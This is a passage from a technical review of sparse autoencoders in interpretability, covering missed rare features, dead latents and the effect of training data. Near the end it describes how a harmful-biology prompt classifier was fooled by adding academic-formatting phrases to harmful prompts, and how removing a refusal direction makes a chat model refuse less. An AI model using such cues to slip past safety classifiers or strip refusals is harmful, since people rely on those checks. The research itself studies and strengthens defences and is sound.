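This bottleneck is in the model itself rather than in an SAE. Plausibly, an SAE trained with a weighted squared error and too little capacity can also drop the least valuable features entirely, instead of storing every feature faintly. But Bal set a separate weight for each feature, which an SAE trainer can't do. Bal's ten features are also gone from the activations, whereas a probe could still find a feature that only the SAE had dropped.

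Bal therefore scored SAEs trained on this network only on the 22 features the network had kept. An SAE with 128 latents, 4 of them active at a time, had a latent close to each of the 22 directions. With 13 active, the SAE matched only 11% of the directions, although its reconstruction error was about 34 times lower. The activations have only eight dimensions, so 13 latents can reconstruct them well without pointing along any true feature. Even in a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 latents that matched a feature's direction never fired when that feature was present.

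### Thousands of features with unequal frequencies

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a far larger test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The most common feature fires in 40% of activations and the rarest in 0.05%, while typical sizes range only from 5 to 4. In the value rule, frequency therefore varies 800-fold and squared size about 1.6-fold. The features are also correlated, and 10,880 of them form hierarchies in which a specific feature can fire only when a more general one does.

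They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, because SAEs trained on language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. If the value rule holds, an SAE of this size should learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) builds its tests on this assumption and treats the other 12,288 features as outside the dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not capture. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activation, detected features best but reconstructed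 activations poorly. Choosing the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would have meant choosing a Matching Pursuit SAE, a type that selects latents one at a time to reconstruct what the earlier choices left over, and that detected features poorly.

These scores measure how well the existing latents track some feature, so they give little information about which features were lost. The benchmark's measure of matching directions averages over only as many pairs as there are latents, so an SAE could miss 12,288 features and still get a perfect score.

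In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested which features SAEs miss. They generated 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents, one per feature. The features' firing probabilities ranged from about 6% down to about 3 in a million. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most frequent. All four explained about 71% of the variance. The value rule suggests why SAEs miss the rare features. Since all the features have the same distribution of sizes, the most frequent 9% account for about 59% of the total value and the most frequent 43% for about 99%, so learning the remaining 57% would reduce the loss very little.

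Differences in frequency can't be the whole explanation, though. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 out of 3,200. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond SAEs* that TopK can fail too. With equal frequencies and 60 features active at a time in 768 dimensions, the average similarity between its latents and the true directions fell from 0.98 to 0.18 when the number of features rose from about 3,000 to about 12,000. Long-tailed frequencies still made recovery worse across the SAE types they tested.

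They then replaced the encoder with a procedure that solves for the best latent values separately for each activation, and added a penalty on similar latents that fire together. This method recovered nearly all the features in all 16 settings, so the activations contained enough information to recover the features that the ordinary SAEs had missed. An auditor who finds a rare feature missing therefore shouldn't assume that the sample caused the omission.

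Rare features may also need longer training. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show that for an isolated feature, the average gradient on its latent's direction is proportional to how often the feature fires. In the four-feature example, plain gradient descent would take 300 times as long to correct the watermark's direction as the texture's. Adam, the usual optimiser, narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Weights of $1/p$ would cancel it but make the steps noisier. Vafaii and colleagues instead divide out the frequency in the update. On *SynthSAEBench* data with a latent for every feature, their method was the best at detecting the rarest quarter of features. It also infers latent values differently from an ordinary SAE, so the frequency correction may explain only part of this result.

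Bal encountered the same problem in a network with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. When each feature was absent from 99% of inputs, about 82% of the features still seemed to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000.

### Correlated features and the wrong sparsity level

An SAE can blend features, but the value rule assumes that it either represents each one or leaves it out. In *Feature Hedging* (2025), an SAE with a single latent has to represent a general feature and a specific one that fires only when the general one does. Its loss is lowest when the latent points somewhere between the general feature and the sum of both.

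How far the latent tilts depends on the sample. Take two features of size one at right angles, say water and waves, and ignore the sparsity penalty. If a fraction $q_1$ of activations has water alone and a fraction $q_2$ has both, a latent at angle $\theta$ from the water direction has an average loss of

$$q_1 \sin^2\theta + q_2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

which is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 2q_2/q_1$. If a tenth of the water patches have waves, the best latent lies about 6 degrees from the water direction. If half of them do, it lies about 32 degrees away. An auditor who oversamples stormy seas would get a latent that is noticeably worse at representing calm water.

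Too few active latents can have the same effect, even if the dictionary has room for every feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) study this by varying L0, the average number of latents active per activation. Their smallest test had five features, each firing 40% of the time, so an average of two were active. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They started another SAE at the correct dictionary but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that dictionary. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction. When the correlations were negative, these latents picked up some of the opposite direction instead.

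In a second test, with 50 features and 11 active on average, they trained an SAE with an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the 50 true directions held to the same L0. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected loss, so training leads away from it. Raising L0 to 11 later in training didn't fully repair an SAE that had started with an L0 of 2, but lowering it from 20 to 11 worked.

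The choice of activations therefore affects both the L0 an SAE needs and which features are correlated. A sample of cluttered photographs has more features per activation than one of plain photographs, so an L0 that suits the plain ones may be too low for the cluttered ones. Waterbirds and water are correlated in the Waterbirds training images, so training would push an SAE with too low an L0 to mix the two. A sample in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds would remove that correlation.

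Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see signs of the same problem in the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0 and tested how well small groups of latents could detect known concepts. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, while many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. Nobody knows the true L0 of these models, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of this peak and the fact that latents become more alike at low L0, as in the toy models.

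### A reweighted loss for dimensions

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of weights in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. In their theory, the activation is $x_p = W_p x$, where $x$ holds the values of the true features and $W_p$ maps them to fewer dimensions. They analyse a simple SAE that uses the same matrix to encode and decode. If the overlapping features form certain regular patterns, the transpose of $W_p$ minimises this SAE's loss, but the latent values can be wrong. In one of their examples, two features with values 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions and mostly cancel, so the latent values are 0.2 and 0. The problem disappears when features are so sparse that they almost never occur together.

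To reduce this error, they change the loss to

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Gamma (x_p - \hat{x}_p) \rVert_2^2, \qquad \Gamma = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma_1, \ldots, \gamma_{n_p})$$

Each $\gamma_i$ multiplies the error in one coordinate of the activation. Every activation still counts equally, so this is a restricted version of the weighting by direction described earlier, with $M = \Gamma^2$. Under their theory, coordinates in which many features interfere should get smaller weights. This interference can't be observed in a real model, so they use substitutes such as the coordinate's variance.

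On synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the reweighted SAE estimated the true feature values better than an ordinary SAE when features were not very sparse. The two had similar error in reconstructing the activations. For the language model Pythia-160M, Cui and colleagues had another language model summarise what activates each latent and then predict the latent's activity from the summary. With the stronger of two weightings, prediction accuracy rose in all 12 layers, by 3.8 percentage points on average. The latents became easier to describe, but the test didn't measure which features had gained or lost a latent.

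Variance weights may well favour the features an SAE would keep anyway, because common and large features produce high variance. If each of the four features in the table had its own coordinate, weighting by variance would again keep the texture and the object part.

In the image test, Cui and colleagues trained SAEs on the representations of a ResNet-18 model and gave more weight to coordinates whose most activating images belonged mainly to one class. This made the SAEs' latents more class-specific by the same measure. For the bird auditor, the same weighting could make an SAE less likely to learn a feature for water. Water can appear behind many kinds of bird, so a coordinate that represents it might get a low weight.

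### From synthetic to real activations

All of these tests depend on choices about how many features there are, how often they fire and how they overlap, and nobody knows the right values for a real model. Choi and colleagues suggest that these choices may explain why some synthetic studies report success and others failure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes a test with 128 equally frequent features. A training method that assigns target frequencies to groups of latents recovered every feature when the targets covered the true frequency of about 9%, but only 3.9% of the features when the targets stopped at 1%. The survey treats this as evidence about that synthetic model, not about rare features of language.

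Repeatedly tuning SAE designs on one synthetic model also risks overfitting to that model. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher had the AI model Claude improve SAE designs on *SynthSAEBench* and suspected that many of the high scores came from such overfitting. The researcher planned to build a set of synthetic models with different properties.

The benchmark also gives every feature a single fixed direction. Michaud and colleagues consider features that vary continuously, such as around a circle. An SAE can cover such a feature with more and more latents, each firing on a shorter arc. If the feature is common, adding another latent for it may reduce the loss more than adding the first latent for a rare feature. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features because a single common feature of this kind took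 up so many latents. They don't know whether this happens in real models. When they let their toy features vary in strength as well as angle, the benefit of extra latents levelled off early.

*SynthSAEBench* can't test the relevance weights in the table because its activations don't feed into a network that produces an output. To test whether such weights stop a dictionary from dropping a shortcut, researchers need a model that uses that shortcut.

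## Missing and dead latents in trained dictionaries

Researchers have no list of a real model's features, so they can't count how many a trained dictionary lacks. But they can pick concepts that the model clearly knows and look for latents that represent them.

### How common a concept must be to get a latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for latents for specific concepts in three SAEs they had trained on middle-layer activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. For each concept, the researchers gave Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. Sonnet could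 list every London borough and name streets in many of them, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

This test is imperfect because it would not have counted a borough latent that ranked sixth, and because a model can name a borough without having a separate feature for it in the middle layer. But these errors probably don't account for the whole 40%.

Templeton and colleagues then examined which concepts get a latent. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and counted how often each name occurs in text resembling the SAEs' training data. Elements that appear often in this text almost always had a latent, while those that appear rarely did not. Larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts.

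For each SAE, they found the frequency at which a concept has an even chance of getting a latent. It was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that are not dead. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so a word had an even chance if it made up a little less than one token in 12 million. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided. In symbols, the chance that a concept with frequency $p$ has a latent in a dictionary with $m$ live latents is roughly

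$$P(\text{latent}) \approx g(m\,p)$$

where $g$ is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of $mp$ that reaches one half when $mp$ is slightly below 1. By this relation, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

The value rule from the synthetic tests helps explain why one curve fits all three SAEs. Templeton and colleagues suggest a connection with Zipf's law. Under this law, the $n$th most common item in a large collection has a frequency of roughly $c/n$, for some constant $c$. If an SAE with $m$ live latents keeps the $m$ most common concepts, the rarest one it keeps has a frequency of roughly $c/m$, so the cut-off frequency is inversely proportional to the number of live latents.

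A strict rule of this kind would give a sudden step instead of a gradual curve. The curve may be gradual because features differ in size as well as frequency. Word counts also measure a concept's frequency imprecisely, since a search for the metal "lead" also finds the verb. Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary go to concepts that already had one. The smallest SAE had one San Francisco latent, while the two larger SAEs had two and eleven narrower latents in its place.

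Templeton and colleagues caution that a concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. For example, one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. An auditor who searches for a single latent would miss the concept, but a probe trained on the latents' activation values could detect it.

Their data also don't separate the effect of a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training data from the effect of its frequency in Sonnet's. They trained the SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to Sonnet's training data, so a concept that is rare in one is rare in the other. The SAE may have had too few examples of the rare elements. Or Sonnet may have had too few, and may represent them so weakly that an SAE would miss them even in a sample full of chemistry. In the value rule, the first explanation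 concerns $p$ and the second concerns $a$. Changing the sample would help much more in the first case than in the second.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in July 2024 that the missing features may far outnumber those found. The largest SAE had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has a hundred or so such places, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found. Olah thinks that features below some frequency may be effectively impossible to find without a much more efficient method. Part of the problem is the amount of data required. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, a dictionary with a billion live latents needs about 80 times as much training data as one with 12 million. Olah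 adds that these features matter less because they are uncommon. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain average behaviour, but less so in a safety audit, where a feature that fires once in a billion tokens could trigger a harmful response.

Rare concepts also go missing from SAEs trained on vision models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches latents to the labelled attributes in CUB, a collection of bird photographs. For the attribute "purple underparts", none of the four images retrieved for the matched latent showed the attribute. The paper attributes the failure to the small number of such birds in the data. This is plausible, though one failed match can't rule out that the vision model barely represents the attribute. Matching latents to labels can also overstate coverage, because larger dictionaries contain more chance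 matches. In the same paper, matching scores rose steadily even for untrained SAEs as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents. Templeton and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem, since a rater had to find the concept in an explanation of what the latent responds to.

### Latents for common words

If common concepts get latents first, many latents should go to short sequences of ordinary words, which make up most of what is common in a sample of text. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35–45% of the latents in a publicly available set of SAEs for the language model GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens.

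They see two reasons for this, which correspond to the two factors in the value rule. The first is frequency. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, many short sequences are more than a million times as common as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. The second is size. The last few tokens account for most of an activation. When Dooms and Wilhelm cut the input to the last three tokens, GPT-2 small's activations were generally close to those for the full text, even in later layers. A feature that depends on something said two paragraphs earlier is therefore likely to be rarer and smaller than a feature for the current word.

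Reconstruction error falls as a token becomes more common. The most common tokens tend to have their own latents, while less common ones share a latent with tokens of similar meaning. In layer 8, a minority of latents didn't respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these latents seemed to represent more interesting meanings.

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to give the SAE a lookup table with one vector per token:

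$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

where $t$ is the current token. Each vector in the table starts as the activation that the model computes for that token alone, and training then adjusts it. The table reconstructs what is typical of the token, so the latents only need to reconstruct how this activation differs from it. In effect this lowers $a$ for token features, and with it their claim on the dictionary, while the sample stays the same.

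In SAEs with the table, fewer than 5% of latents activated on any single token. These SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs while using about 25% fewer active latents, and they reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality 6 to 10 times faster. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 latents from each SAE, without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. The average for TopK SAEs rose from 1.7 to 3.0 with the table. They call this result preliminary because the sample is small. It also doesn't identify any particular missing feature that gained a latent.

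Sampling common tokens less often would also free some of these latents. But unlike the lookup table, it would remove many activations in which a common token carries information from far back in the text, such as the full stop at the end of a deceptive statement.

### What the reconstruction error contains

If no latent reconstructs feature $i$, the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ should contain that feature's contribution, $f_i w_i$. A linear map could predict this term from $x$ if the features' directions overlap little. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error a linear map can predict. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, fitted the map on part of this data and tested it on the rest.

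The map predicted about half of the variance in the error vector, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with a linear probe explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. The SAEs' tendency to make reconstructions slightly too short doesn't explain how well the map predicted the error vector. If it did, the predicted error would point almost exactly along the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

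Engels and colleagues think that features the SAE has yet to learn are mostly in the linearly predictable part of its error. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part separately. The SAE for the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability. These differences are small, and the way the two parts change with dictionary size is stronger evidence. In the middle layers, the predictable part shrinks as the SAE gets larger with the number of active latents held fixed, while the unpredictable part stays about the same size. Both parts harm the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

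Larger SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a constant predicts a larger SAE's error well. This is partly because the unpredictable part of the error stays on the same tokens as the dictionary grows. Another possible reason, based on the value rule, is that features too rare for both SAEs are missing from both, so both do badly on texts that depend on many of them. An auditor who suspects that an SAE handles some texts badly therefore shouldn't expect a somewhat larger SAE trained on the same sample to do much better on them.

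Reconstruction error is still a poor way to find very rare features. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 10 million and makes up a tenth of the squared length of those activations. If all activations are about the same length, leaving the feature out adds a hundred-millionth of the total squared length to the error. An SAE could therefore explain 99% of the variance and lack thousands of such features. The 247,000 activations of Engels and colleagues probably wouldn't include one example of this feature.

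Some of the error may also come from the SAE's architecture rather than the activations it was trained on. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each SAE architecture assumes a particular arrangement of concepts in the activations and can entirely miss concepts that don't fit that arrangement. Training on more examples of such a concept wouldn't necessarily produce a latent for it.

### Why latents die before training starts

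Dead latents can have a different cause. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on models of text, images, proteins and DNA. Almost none of the latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. Most of the dead latents were dead before training began.

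At that point the biases are zero, and each latent's encoder weights $w_i$ form a random direction of length one. If $\mu$ is the mean activation, the value that enters the latent's ReLU splits into two terms:

$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal depends on the input's content. Simon and colleagues give the example of one coordinate that is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of 0.01 on that coordinate gives a latent a shift of +10, so it fires on every input, while a weight of −0.01 gives a shift of −10, so it never fires. Only latents with a weight very close to zero on that coordinate fire depending on the input's content.

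Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. They first normalise each activation, because otherwise a few very long activations would inflate $\sigma$ and hide the problem.

When $\gamma$ is high, a latent can die in two ways. Its shift may be so negative that no input makes its pre-activation positive, so the ReLU always outputs zero. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also have positive values but never rank among the $k$ largest, because the latents with the largest shifts fill the top $k$ on every input.

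The share of latents that die in the first way follows from $\gamma$. In $d$ dimensions, the shifts of random latents have a roughly normal distribution with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, and a typical latent's signal has standard deviation $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26. A latent is dead if its shift is below $-C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, since even the largest signal can't make up for it. Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the shifts cancels $d$ and gives

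$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

For TopK, a latent has to beat the $k$th largest value among $n$ latents instead of zero. When $\gamma$ is large, the same latents win almost every time, so this bar is nearly constant. It lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above the average shift, and so

$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

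With 8,192 latents, of which 64 can be active, $t_k$ is 2.42. For AlphaFold3, $\gamma$ is about 15. The first formula then predicts that the ReLU silences 39% of latents. The second predicts that 98% never reach the top 64, including the 39% that the ReLU silences. At the start of training, about 98% were in fact dead.

Simon and colleagues compared $\gamma$ with the share of dead latents before training in 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. These correlations alone don't establish a cause, but the share of dead latents also rose steadily as they increased $\gamma$ directly in synthetic activations. On some layers of ESM3, a protein model, the ReLU formula overestimates the number of dead latents because occasional extreme values in the activations activate latents that the formula counts as dead.

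Training can revive dead latents, but often slowly. Latents that TopK excludes because others are larger tend to recover once those others shrink. A latent whose input is always negative receives no gradient, so it can recover only if the SAE's bias changes to absorb the mean. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, these latents stayed dead. Even a trainable bias learns slowly, because live latents soon learn to reconstruct the mean and leave little error for the bias to correct. In synthetic data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. Recovery also depends on the length of the mean. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 have about the same $\gamma$ and started with about 98% of latents dead. But AlphaFold3's mean was 160 times as long, and after the same amount of training 98% of its latents were still dead, compared with 83% for the ESM3 layer.

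### Subtracting the mean

If the mean causes these deaths, subtracting it in advance should prevent them. To test this, Simon and colleagues set the SAE's bias to the centre of the activations before training. This reduced the share of dead latents at the start from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. At the end of training on a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead without centring and almost none with it.

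The revived latents also represented features that had been missing. Simon and colleagues checked 187 known biological concepts in this layer of ESM3. An uncentred SAE with 8,192 latents had latents for 73 of them, while a centred SAE with only 2,048 latents had latents for 100. Both SAEs were trained on proteins from the same database, so the features missing from the first SAE don't show that the sample lacked examples of them.

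Centring doesn't always prevent dead latents. In Evo1, a model of DNA, four directions account for 99% of the variance in the activations. Latents that don't align with these directions rarely vary enough to be selected, and 73% were still dead at initialisation after centring. Rescaling the activations so that every direction has equal variance prevented these deaths. Latents can also die during training, for example when the sparsity penalty is too high. A centred SAE for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 had no dead latents at the start of training, but about 80% of its latents died under the strongest penalty.

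The choice of activations affects the number of dead latents in one way, by determining the mean used for centring. In some vision and language models, a few extremely long activations pull the mean far from the typical activation. For one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, 58% of latents were dead at initialisation without centring, and subtracting the mean raised this to 92%. When Simon and colleagues instead subtracted the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations, no latents were dead. Filtering out the longest activations before taking the mean would probably have a similar effect.

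Centring also reduces the value of a latent for a very common feature. If a feature of size $a$ occurs in a fraction $p$ of activations, a bias can reconstruct its average, $pa$, without using a latent. A latent for the feature then lowers the error by about $p(1-p)a^2$ instead of $pa^2$. The difference is tiny for rare features. But if the bird auditor trained an SAE only on patches that all show water to the same degree, the water component would be part of the mean, and a water latent would not lower the error. Oversampling water makes a water latent more valuable only until water appears in half of the patches.

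### Remedies based on poorly reconstructed inputs

Older remedies mostly use the SAE's own errors to give dead latents something to do. One of them is AuxK, an extra loss that Gao and colleagues used. It takes the error that the live latents leave, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and uses the dead latents with the largest values, typically 512 of them, to produce a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of that error. Training then minimises

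$$\ell(x) + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32, at about 10% more computing cost. Activations with a large error contribute most to the extra term, so AuxK tends to move dead latents towards whatever the SAE reconstructs badly.

In the middle layer of ESM3, AuxK reduced the share of dead latents from 75% to about 25%. Simon and colleagues attribute the remaining dead latents to AuxK applying the ReLU before it reconstructs the error, which leaves latents whose values are always negative without a gradient. AuxK mainly prevents more latents from dying, by keeping them above zero while the latents that TopK selects shrink.

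Resampling is more drastic. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes it, researchers periodically restart dead latents using inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. In an influential version from 2023, they do this at four points in training, for every latent that hasn't fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs and draw one input for each dead latent, with probability

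$$\pi(x) \propto \ell(x)^2$$

They then set the latent's direction to that of the chosen input and give it small encoder weights in the same direction, so that at first it fires only weakly and only on similar inputs.

This is unequal-probability sampling, and each patch's inclusion probability depends on the current dictionary. Suppose the bird auditor's SAE has no water latent, water appears in 1% of patches, and the loss on those patches is four times as high as on the others. Each water patch is then 16 times as likely to be drawn as any other patch, so about 14% of the restarted latents begin at a water patch, even if nobody knew in advance that water was missing.

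The rule also favours long activations, even more strongly than the training loss does. If the loss has no sparsity term and the SAE reconstructs two activations with the same relative error, an activation ten times as long as the other is 10,000 times as likely to be drawn. Engels and colleagues suggest that SAEs can't learn part of the error. If so, some latents will start at inputs where they can't reduce the error much.

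Resampling changes only where a latent starts. Training continues with the ordinary unweighted loss, so if capacity is scarce, a latent that starts at a water patch may end up representing something more common. It is more likely to keep representing water if the SAE has spare latents. Like weighting, resampling can't recover features that the sample excludes.

*Aligned Training* (2026) instead changes the training method, without adding resampling or an auxiliary loss. For both language models in the comparison, standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents had about 20% dead latents, while SAEs trained with this method had almost none. The number of active latents can also matter. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), SAEs with few active latents needed much more data to revive their dead latents, and some never revived all of them, even with an auxiliary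 loss.

### What the two symptoms say about sampling

A high number of dead latents is weak evidence of a biased sample. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with the same settings on activations from different layers of ESM3, using the same kind of protein data. More than 80% of latents were dead in early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones, a difference that the choice of proteins can't explain.

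A low percentage of dead latents isn't evidence of good coverage either, because coverage depends on how many latents are alive. Of Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs, the smallest had only 2% dead latents and the largest had 65%, yet the largest had latents for far rarer concepts. For example, the two larger SAEs had a group of latents about earthquakes, and no latent in the smallest seemed related to that group.

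Some latents that count as dead may only fire rarely. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it didn't fire on any of 10 million tokens. But a latent that responds perfectly to a word making up one token in 12 million, close to the largest SAE's cut-off, has about a 43% chance of not firing on a random sample of 10 million tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions a stricter threshold of one activation in 10,000 tokens, which would count every such latent as dead, though it adds that the threshold should depend on the situation. An auditor who deletes dead latents should first run them on text chosen to contain rare concepts.

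Reviving dead latents would improve coverage only modestly. If all 34 million latents in the largest SAE were alive and the same curve still applied, the cut-off would fall from one token in 12 million to one in 34 million. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would still be about 30 times too rare. Oversampling could achieve more for a chosen concept. If the cut-off depends on frequency in the SAE's own sample, sampling this concept about 80 times as often would give it an even chance of a latent without enlarging the dictionary. If instead the model represents the concept weakly because it was rare in the model's training data, 80 times may not be nearly enough. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by changing the SAE's sample while keeping the model fixed.

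## Experiments that oversample chosen topics or hard examples

Several groups have changed an SAE's training text while keeping the model fixed. Anthropic's interpretability team described one such experiment with Claude 3 Sonnet in September 2024. Even the team's dictionary of 34 million latents had few latents specific to biological weapons, and the most relevant ones responded to dangerous or illegal goods in general. After the team added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix, the new dictionary had latents for particular aspects of the subject.

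This suggests that the earlier SAE missed these features because they were rare in its sample, rather than because Sonnet represented them weakly. But Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like something a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The note doesn't report how much text the team added, how many latents changed or what the dictionary lost as a result.

### A classifier for harmful biology prompts

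Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, October 2024) tested whether dictionaries trained on data that oversamples a topic help to tell harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. They trained linear classifiers on synthetic prompts, with either raw activations or SAE latents as input. On a test set containing prompts in other languages and in encodings such as base64, latents from a dictionary whose training mix was 90% biology scored 0.96 and raw activations scored 0.90. The score is the chance that a classifier rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

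This gap is between latents and raw activations, so it doesn't measure the effect of oversampling. In a separate comparison that did, oversampling biology in the SAE's training data improved the latent-based classifier on every test set except the human-written one. The synthetic test sets may share phrasing with the synthetic text in the SAE's training data, which could explain part of the improvement.

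Bricken and colleagues found one such habit, requests about academic formatting. A latent for these requests was active in 10–15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, mostly in harmless ones, and the classifier associated it with harmlessness. When they added phrases that activate this latent to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier rated almost all of them harmless. The dictionary's latents made the cue easy to spot, but an SAE trained on synthetic text could just as easily learn the text's habits as its topic.

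### Chat data and the refusal direction

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) give the most informative comparison of training texts in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using the Pile and the other using LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings.

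The target was the refusal direction, the average difference between the model's activations at the end of harmful instructions and at the end of harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model refuse less, so a good dictionary should be able to rebuild it from a few latents. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate the direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

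The chat SAE's latent fired mostly at the end of harmful requests. The closest latent in the Pile SAE seemed to respond to harmful subjects more broadly, often on the harmful words themselves. Kissane and colleagues think this is because web text often mentions harmful things but rarely contains harmful instructions. They also removed each latent's direction from the model while it responded to 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat SAE's latent reduced refusals more than removing the Pile SAE's latent, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself, so the chat SAE's latent matched something the model uses that the Pile SAE had no latent for.

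They then trained two more SAEs on the base version of the model, before chat training. The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model for the chat model's refusal direction, since an SAE trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed that direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile.

They trained only one SAE per combination, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across random seeds. A gap of one latent against 32 seems too large for chance alone, but repeated runs would be needed to confirm that.

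The gap may also be smaller for better general SAEs. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the original SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public set for Google's Gemma 2 models, reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86. Further training on conversations raised this to 0.98. The similarity is measured on the whole reconstruction, so it doesn't show whether any single latent represents refusal.

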